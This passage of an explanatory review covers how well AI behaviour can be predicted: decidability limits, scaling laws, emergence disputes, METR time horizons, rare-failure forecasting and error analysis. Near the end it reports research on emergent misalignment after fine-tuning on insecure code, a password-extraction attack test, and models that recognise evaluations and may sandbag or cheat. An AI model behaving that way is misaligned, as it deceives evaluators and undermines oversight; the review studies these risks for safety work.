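The same problem arises with agents, because a developer can run a language model in a loop, where it acts, reads the result and acts again, with no guarantee that the loop will end. Melo and colleagues suggest stopping the loop after a fixed number of steps, or giving the system a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward. Either method makes questions about the system decidable, though not necessarily practical to answer. The researchers acknowledge that neither makes the system safe, since a program that stops on time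 can still be harmful.

### Self-modifying systems

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that restricting AI systems to finite machines only moves the difficulty. He accepts that questions about one fixed, finite system are decidable. But in the worst case they are PSPACE-hard, so they are at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. He adds that no procedure can check whether a property holds on every possible finite machine. This follows from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can tell, for every statement in formal logic, whether it is true of all finite structures.

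Developers usually want a guarantee for the computers they have, not for computers of every possible size. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of these machines. But if the developers limit its memory, the number of possible machines is finite and the question is decidable again, though it may still be intractable.

He also claims that no algorithm can tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. His proof doesn't support this, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a program has the desired property if it gives an answer to every input, and the modification makes it fail on every input except 0. A program that has the property now is therefore certain to lose it, although no algorithm can decide whether the program had the property to begin with. The claim does hold for some other modifications,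 but a developer could allow only modifications that come with a proof that they are safe.

### Choosing systems that people can check

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no checker can always be right, always reach a verdict and always be fast. The obvious choice is to give up a verdict in some cases. Many programming languages already do this with type checkers, which reject any program they can't show to be free of certain errors, even though some of the rejected programs would have worked. An AI developer could similarly use only systems that a checker had approved.

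Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. They also describe a simpler design, in which a filter inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The final output always satisfies the filter, whatever the model does.

The guarantee depends on how good the filter is. A filter that looks at one email at a time might approve ten harmless emails that together carry out a fraud. Most existing filters for language models are themselves trained models, so they don't come with a proof. Nobody has yet built a system as capable as today's large language models entirely from proven parts. This is a serious practical obstacle, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is permanent.

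### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued that some processes are computationally irreducible. To find out what such a process will do after a million steps, one has to work through all million. Many other processes have shortcuts. Astronomers, for example, can calculate the date of an eclipse without following the Moon minute by minute.

Wolfram studied rows of black and white cells, where a simple rule determines each row from the one above. Under one such rule, a cell is black whenever the cell directly above it or either of that cell's neighbours is black. If the first row has one black cell, the row after *n* steps has 2*n* + 1 black cells, so anyone can calculate the number without drawing the rows in between.

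Another rule, Rule 30, is almost as simple. A cell turns black if its left neighbour was black or if at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black, but not if both conditions held. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the rows begin 1, 111, 11001, 1101111. The cells in the middle column soon look random, and Wolfram knew of no quick way to calculate the millionth. He couldn't prove that none exists, so irreducibility was a conjecture even in this famous example, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

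Computational irreducibility is even harder to establish for a trained model. Yampolskiy cites Wolfram's idea in support of unpredictability, but doesn't show that it applies to any particular AI system. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims to prove, from the theorems of Gödel and Turing, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. Such a result would not rule out predicting most of a system's behavior. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, including Rule 30, yet most of what it does is easy to foresee. To show that there is no shortcut for predicting a given model, someone would have to prove that no faster program gives the same answers, and computer scientists have rarely managed such proofs even for simple tasks.

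Partial shortcuts for predicting a language model's output already exist. Developers often have a much smaller model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. This saves time only because many of the predictions are right. A predictor that is right about most tokens will probably still get at least one wrong in a long answer, so these shortcuts don't give exact predictions. They may still be good enough when the exact words don't matter.

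Some irreducible processes become predictable when one describes only their large-scale behaviour, as the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found in work that Yampolskiy himself cites. Similarly, a steward can predict that a stadium will be empty an hour after the match without knowing which way any particular fan will walk. Forecasts of how a model's average error falls as developers make it larger also describe only large-scale behaviour.

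Harm may depend on a detail that a forecast of average performance misses. If an agent deletes a company's database in one of every ten thousand runs, even a good forecast of this kind won't show which run to stop. Developers can find out what a model does by running it before release, even if there is no faster way to predict its behavior. But for an agent, they would also have to reproduce the people, websites and other programs it will encounter, which are much harder to copy than the model.

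### What past behaviour implies about new situations

Since nobody can rehearse every situation, it matters how much an agent's past behaviour reveals about its choices in a new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, answer this question for agents that meet certain conditions:

- The agent behaves as if it had a model of how the world works, including what causes what, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. Utility is a score between 0 and 1 for how good the result is.
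- The agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each possible decision in the environment where it was trained.
- Observers can see the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the results, including the utility. They have seen it try every option, but can't see its model.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

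Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. There are at least two models of the world that agree perfectly about the training environment but disagree about these patients:

| | Success of A | Success of B | What the AI would choose |
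|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

Observers who have seen only the training environment can't tell which model the AI has, so they can't predict its choice.

They can still calculate the range of possibilities. In training, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. B worked for all of them (40% of all patients) and A worked for half of them (20% of all patients). Nobody has seen what happens when the other 60% have that blood pressure. If B fails for all of that 60% and A always works, B succeeds for 40% of all patients and A for 20% + 60% = 80%. If B always works for them and A always fails, B succeeds for 100% and A for 20%. So the AI may believe anything from B being 40 percentage points worse than A to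 B being 80 points better.

Observers can rule out an option if its best case is worse than another option's worst case. Suppose instead that 90% of the training patients had the relevant blood pressure, and that B again worked for all of them and A for half. B would then succeed for at least 90% of patients and A for at most 55% (the 45% it worked for plus the remaining 10%), so the AI would certainly choose B. With these success rates, observers can predict this choice whenever more than two thirds of the training patients had that blood pressure. An agent is therefore more predictable in situations that resemble those it has often met.

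Bellot and colleagues prove that these bounds are tight, which means that for any value between the two extremes, some model of the world fits all the observations and gives that value. A better analysis of the same data therefore couldn't narrow the range without further assumptions. If the agent knows that something about certain variables has changed, but not how, observers can't rule out any of its options. Observing the agent in several environments can only narrow the range.

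The assumptions are demanding, but Bellot and colleagues show that observers can relax some of them if they accept wider bounds. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, the range in the medical example grows to between 55 points worse and 88 points better. The AI may also have learned a goal other than the health measure its developers intended. If at least 90% of the healthy results are also successes under the AI's own goal, the range is at most from 64 points worse to 82 points better. If nobody knows how its goal relates to health, observers can infer nothing about its choice from its past behaviour.

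Past behaviour also reveals little about whether an agent believes it is acting fairly. On one common definition, a decision is fair if the agent would expect the same result had the person belonged to a different group, such as a different sex. Bellot and colleagues prove that every pattern of behaviour is consistent both with the agent believing that the person's group makes no difference to the result and with it believing that the group makes a large difference.

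Observers can learn somewhat more about harm. B harms a patient, compared with A, if A would have worked and B doesn't. If A works for 90% of patients and B for 60%, a grounded AI must believe that B harms at least 30% of them. (The general formula in the paper seems to contain an error, since it implies that a treatment harms everyone when both treatments always work.)

These limits come from a lack of evidence. More computing power wouldn't let observers determine which model of the world the medical AI has, but testing it on simulated patients who take the second drug would at least show which treatment it prefers for them. Looking inside the network might also help, although Bellot and colleagues assume only that the agent behaves as if it had such a model, so the weights may contain nothing that clearly corresponds to one.

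## Forecasting capabilities before a model is trained

Before a training run starts, there is no model to observe, so developers who want to predict its capabilities have to extrapolate from smaller or earlier models. Such predictions are useful because a large run is very expensive and the finished model may have dangerous capabilities.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or computing power. The error is the −log *p* that pre-training reduces, averaged over many tokens. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in slightly different notation is

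error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers choose the other five numbers to fit the models they have already trained. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty.

As an invented example, suppose there is so much data that the last term hardly matters. A developer trains three small models and forecasts two larger ones:

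| Number of weights | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.0 (measured) |
| 10 million | 3.0 (measured) |
| 100 million | 2.5 (measured) |
| 1 billion | 2.25 (forecast) |
| 10 billion | 2.125 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in size halves the part of the error above 2, so E is 2 and the exponent a is about 0.3. Under this forecast, the typical probability of the right token will rise from about 8% in the largest model trained so far to about 12% in the model with 10 billion weights.

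Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the developer had trained the third model slightly badly and measured 2.55 instead of 2.5, the same method would have forecast 2.26 for the largest model, turning an error of 0.05 in the third model's result into an error of 0.13 in the forecast.

Such mistakes are common because small models are sensitive to training settings, such as how much the program changes the weights at each step. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate for a model with 268 million weights. Few researchers search that thoroughly. Even two influential early studies disagreed. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) concluded that developers should increase the number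 of weights much faster than the amount of data, and as a result several early language models were trained on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that both should grow at the same rate.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that scaling curves for the average error span more than seven orders of magnitude, or over ten million to one. Few forecasts of complicated systems hold over such a wide range.

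### Why the average error leaves skills open

An average over all kinds of text can hide a large change in one skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model reduces the error on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The larger model gives the right answer a probability of about 90%, compared with less than 1% for the smaller one, but this lowers the average error by only about 0.0005. Even an excellent forecast of the average could therefore fail to show whether the model would be able to add.

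Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical errors can differ substantially on particular tasks. Lourie and colleagues rely on the more encouraging finding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they have the same error, even if their sizes and designs differ. But a developer can use this finding only after someone has trained and tested a model with that error. In the largest training runs, developers aim for a lower error than any earlier model reached, so they have no earlier model to use for comparison.

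### Capabilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, and they say nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. In their typical example, performance stays close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above it.

A capability that is missing at one size may still appear in a larger model of much the same kind. Versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights could hardly add three-digit numbers, and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion weights to do so. In another test, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was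 the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later did better than chance without the changes they had suggested.

The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data could produce it in a smaller model. They are also cautious about how researchers score answers, which later became the main subject of the dispute.

### The dispute about metrics

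Suppose that a problem takes 30 steps and the answer counts only if every step is right. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of a right answer is the accuracy per step multiplied by itself 30 times:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 30 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

Accuracy per step improves gradually, but someone who sees only the final answers would say that models suddenly learned to solve the problem as accuracy per step rose from 90% to 99%. On a test with 100 questions, a model with 80% accuracy per step would probably get none right and appear to have no ability.

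In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this effect explains much of the evidence for emergence. They had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they required every digit to be right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for the longer answers. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. When they asked more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the strict rule.

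They then looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores, which gave credit only for matching the right answer exactly or for choosing the right option. The researchers also produced an "emergent" ability in image-recognition networks by giving a network credit only if it classified every image in a set correctly, which made gradual progress look like a jump.

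This was strong evidence that some of the reported jumps came from the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument, since they found that on six tasks the models' error improved while their scores were still close to chance. But they objected that this improvement didn't explain why the scores rose when they did, or let anyone predict the model size at which they would rise.

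Later work found jumps that remain when the score is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Its continuous scores included the probability that a model gave to the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). Both scores started to improve only when the model's pre-training error had fallen below a threshold, just as ordinary accuracy did. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since other researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and even within single training runs.

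A smooth metric may also be of little use for forecasting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may identify the smooth metric only after the ability has appeared. Suppose a cyberattack has 30 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If testers had recorded error rates per step of 20%, 10% and 5% in models of increasing size, they could reasonably have forecast 2.5% for the next model, which gives a 47% chance of completing all 30 steps. But they would have needed to know beforehand which steps to measure.

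The evidence still supports the claims that large models have abilities that small ones lack and that many of the jumps in measured ability were partly products of the scoring. Some of the jumps could have been foreseen, but a better metric does not always make them foreseeable.

### Luck in training

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, which hides another source of jumps in capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, varying the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. They taught the models to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

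At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The share of models that learned the method rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on chance. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the model's largest error on any token of the answer.

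They found something similar in a language model with half a billion weights. They made 80 copies of the model, replaced parts of each copy's last layers with random weights, and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some copies learned to answer in the right format and others scored close to zero. A model three times as large learned the format every time. These experiments are a substitute for training a large model from scratch 80 times, which would take much more computation, and nobody knows how much luck matters in the largest runs. Where luck matters, the best possible forecast from a model's size and data is a probability, such as a 70% chance that the model will learn the skill.

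### How often forecasts of test scores hold

Multiple-choice tests are simple to score, but it is hard to forecast how well a model will do on them. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of models on twelve such tests, following each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

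On a test of school science, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the right answer was closely related to the computing power used to train it. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing this probability by the total for all the answer options reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

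The wrong options make multiple-choice scores hard to forecast. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives them 6% and 7%. A forecaster might have expected the probability of the right answer to triple, but the model now picks the wrong one. To forecast the score, one must also forecast the probability of each wrong option. The Brier score, a remedy Schaeffer helped propose in 2023, also depends on the wrong options, so using it didn't restore the correlation between score and scale.

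In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often such forecasts could work. They re-examined 46 tasks that other researchers had used to study how a model's scores relate to its pre-training error. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

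Results on the same task could also differ between studies. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used different models and a different question format. Results even depended on the text used to measure the error. On one reading test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured the error on computer code.

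The 39% describes one set of models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better techniques may overcome the problem, and some evidence already supports this. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted test scores directly from computing power, without first predicting the pre-training error. When they kept the number of training tokens per weight fixed, a simple formula described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests for models with up to 17 billion weights. It also extrapolated better than the usual two-stage method. This suggests that some of the irregularity comes from comparing models that differ in too many ways at once.

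Developers also want to know how well a model will do after further training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 models to estimate what scores are attainable with a given amount of pre-training. They estimated the score that 98% of models should stay below, then checked their estimates against models released in the following months. For a model pre-trained with 10^24 operations, enough to train 100 billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens, that score is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

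On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the line was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the line kept moving up as developers found better ways to train models. The researchers checked the line only for amounts of computing power already seen in the earlier models. The results are good evidence that forecasts can stay accurate for a few months, but they don't show that anyone can forecast the scores of a much larger model.

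### Forecasts for reinforcement learning

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but the methods for forecasting its results are newer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that scores during this stage follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. The researchers ran experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time, then extended such a curve to predict the scores of a single 100,000-hour run. The actual scores stayed close to the curve. But forecasters can extend a curve only after reinforcement learning has produced some results.

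Predicting which problems the training will fix is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares separate training runs that started from the same model. The runs tended to improve on the same problems, so the gains were far from random. Yet the signals available before training captured only about 28% of the predictable variation in gains for one starting model and 41% for another. A finished model from a different group predicted the gains better. Forecasters may therefore be able to learn most of what they need to know, but only after someone has done a similar run.

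*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests a test that takes little compute: let the model attempt each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. If the model sometimes finds the answer, reinforcement learning can reward those correct attempts. However, *What Will Post-Training Fix?* reports that the model's original success rate on an individual problem predicts its final accuracy well but its improvement only weakly.

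A new way of training models can also make old evidence misleading. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method that estimates how capable newer models are by comparing their answers with those of older models on tests that have become too easy. When reasoning models arrived in early 2025, the method underestimated their mathematical ability because none of the older models used to calibrate it were like them.

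All these forecasts are about tests that already exist, because researchers can't fit a curve to scores on a test that nobody has thought of. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* points out that researchers don't know how many capabilities a model has, so they can't tell how many they have missed.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, tries to describe progress with one number that doesn't depend on any single test. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, not the time the agent spends on it, which is usually several times shorter.

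METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One such curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the agent completes half of the two-hour tasks, 80% of the half-hour tasks and 20% of the eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only half an hour.

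The history of this measure shows that a trend can fit past data well and still forecast poorly. In March 2025, METR found that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before, had a horizon of about one hour. At that rate, horizons would have reached about four hours fourteen months later, in May 2026. That month, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, four or more times what the old trend predicted.

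The exponential trend held up much better than its estimated rate. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, a two-hour horizon would grow to 34 hours within a year, compared with less than seven hours if it doubled every seven months. A forecaster has to choose which period to extrapolate from, and can't tell from the data whether recent growth will last.

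METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a 50% horizon, it needs both tasks that the agent completes and tasks that it fails, but very few of its tasks are long enough for the best agents to fail. The January update had already increased, from 14 to 31, the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours.

The estimates also depend on METR's choices. METR has given GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its estimate was 3 hours 34 minutes with the tasks it used from January 2026. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less. METR says the results become more sensitive to such choices as agents complete more of the tasks.

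A 50% chance of success is the wrong threshold for many safety questions. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, for example, may need it to succeed 99 times in 100. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier tasks. To check a forecast that next year's best model will have a 100-hour horizon, METR will need much longer tasks and people with the time to complete them.

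## Forecasting behaviour from tests of a finished model

After training a model, developers can test it directly instead of extrapolating from smaller models. But they can try only a tiny share of the prompts people will later send, so they still have to infer how the model will behave on the rest.

How much testers can infer depends on whether they are testing a capability or a propensity. If a model finds a security flaw in a program even once, it is capable of finding flaws like that one. If it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly. To assess a propensity, testers need to know how often the model behaves in a certain way in real use. A model that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a hundred is a very different problem from one that does so in one out of a billion. To estimate the rate, testers need a sample that resembles real use.

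### What a clean test record implies

Suppose developers run a million tests and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000. This is about e^−3, or 5%, for *p* = 3 in a million, and lower for higher rates. So 3 in a million is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, the bound after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*.

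At a billion queries a day, an upper bound of 3 failures per million queries allows for about 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, developers would need to run about three billion tests without a failure, which is as many queries as the system receives in three days.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If testers write 1,000 prompts and make 1,000 small variations of each, the model may respond to all the variations of a prompt in the same way. In that case, they have effectively run only 1,000 tests, and the bound rises to 0.3%, or three million failures a day.

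The calculation also assumes that each kind of prompt is as common in the tests as it will be after release. This is rarely true for long, because people find new uses for a model and attackers keep changing their prompts until one works. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A record of passes and failures leaves out how close the model came to failing. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time will usually pass a single test, and so will one that gets a harmful answer one time in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that haven't happened yet:

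1. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability *p* that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. They can sample many replies or, for one particular wording, calculate *p* from the model's token probabilities.
2. They convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
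4. They extend the line to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

A straight line on this scale means that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor whenever prompts become ten times rarer. In this invented example, it halves:

| How rare the prompt is | −log *p* | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.03% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 14% (forecast) |
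| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% (forecast) |

Developers who tried 1,000 such prompts once each would probably see no harmful reply. After 100,000 prompts, they should expect to have tried at least one that produces a harmful reply in more than a third of attempts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. The theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

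To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more, although most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

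Small risks add up over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and always to prompts from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that forecasts were far too low when the test set lacked a rare kind of prompt. They told a model to keep a password secret and then tried to extract it. About 3 in 1,000 of their prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against that model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while the 891 prompts that represented real use usually contained at least one. If a model's responses to common prompts carry little information about its responses to rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common prompts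 can correct this error.

Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts from real users that were marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. This forecast was also too low, for all eleven models they tested.

One proposal is to change the model instead of the forecasting method, by training it further until its worst failures lie close to the line used for the forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment meant to raise a risk score. The reported tests cover only models with up to eight billion weights.

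Testers can also make failures common enough to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, sample replies from that version, and correct for the difference. If a harmful reply is 200 times as likely from the unsafe version, it counts as 1/200 of a failure. The method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples at that rate would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. But it works on one prompt at a time, so testers still have to find the dangerous prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

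### Predicting success on a single task

A failure rate over many uses, like an average test score, is little help to someone who wants to know whether a model will manage one particular task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition doesn't show which problems it can solve, even if we know which are easy and which are hard.

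Zhou and colleagues use a language model to rate each question on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, several areas of knowledge, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and the model follows written descriptions of the levels. The researchers checked that its ratings agreed with people's. They collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and used them to work out what levels 15 language models could handle.

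Suppose a model can handle level 4 in logical reasoning but only level 2 in understanding what other people think. It should then fail a question that requires level 1 in reasoning and level 4 in understanding others, because the second requirement exceeds its ability. For more exact predictions, the researchers train a small program on the ratings and the model's past results. It predicted success on individual questions better than methods that work directly from the text, especially on new kinds of tasks.

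The approach has so far dealt with capabilities, using questions with gradable answers. Rating how hard a request is doesn't show whether the model will refuse it. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for propensities, but testers would first have to work out which features of a situation lead a model to behave badly.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Test results also apply only to the weights that were tested. Companies often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. They might expect this to change its behaviour only on similar tasks.

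In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that the effects can spread much further. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned several models on replies containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

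Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that was presented as educational. So the flawed code wasn't enough by itself, and the apparent reason for writing it seems to have mattered. The training examples fit at least two lessons, "write insecure code" and "do harm". As with Bellot and colleagues' medical AI, someone who saw the model only in situations like its training examples couldn't tell which lesson it had learned.

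A developer who tested the fine-tuned models only on programming would have missed the change. Reinforcement learning can also teach misconduct that nobody intended, which is one reason to test checkpoints as well as the finished model.

### Consistent and random errors

Some errors are hard to foresee because the model doesn't repeat them. One test can reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. When its mistakes vary between attempts, testers can estimate how often it will fail, but not when or how.

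Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds of error with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10 and the model makes four attempts:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
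|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The researchers call the last column error-incoherence. They measured versions of it on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer and on tasks where they took more actions.

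Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more random. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may make only one or two of the possible answers seem plausible, while a long one can be made to support almost any of them. If so, the pattern comes from the questions, not the models. Forecasters could still use it, but they would have less reason to expect it on other kinds of tasks.

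Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as random as those of smaller models, or more so. The share of error that comes from variance can also rise when a model becomes both more accurate and more consistent. For example, if a larger model reduces bias² from 4 to 0.1 and variance from 4 to 0.9, that share rises from 50% to 90%.

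Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the experiments can't support this conclusion, partly because errors caused by a lack of ability differ from errors caused by a bad propensity. That seems right, since a model that gives varied wrong answers to physics questions might still pursue a goal consistently. The research team acknowledged in a reply that some of its writing had overstated the implications. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, later said that they had revised their own blog post to clarify what the measure covers.

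Averaging several answers to the same question partly remedies random errors. With o4-mini, it reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email can't average that action with other attempts.

### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could make that assumption false. A model might behave well because it recognises a safety test, or behave badly because it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real. In a capability test, it might deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

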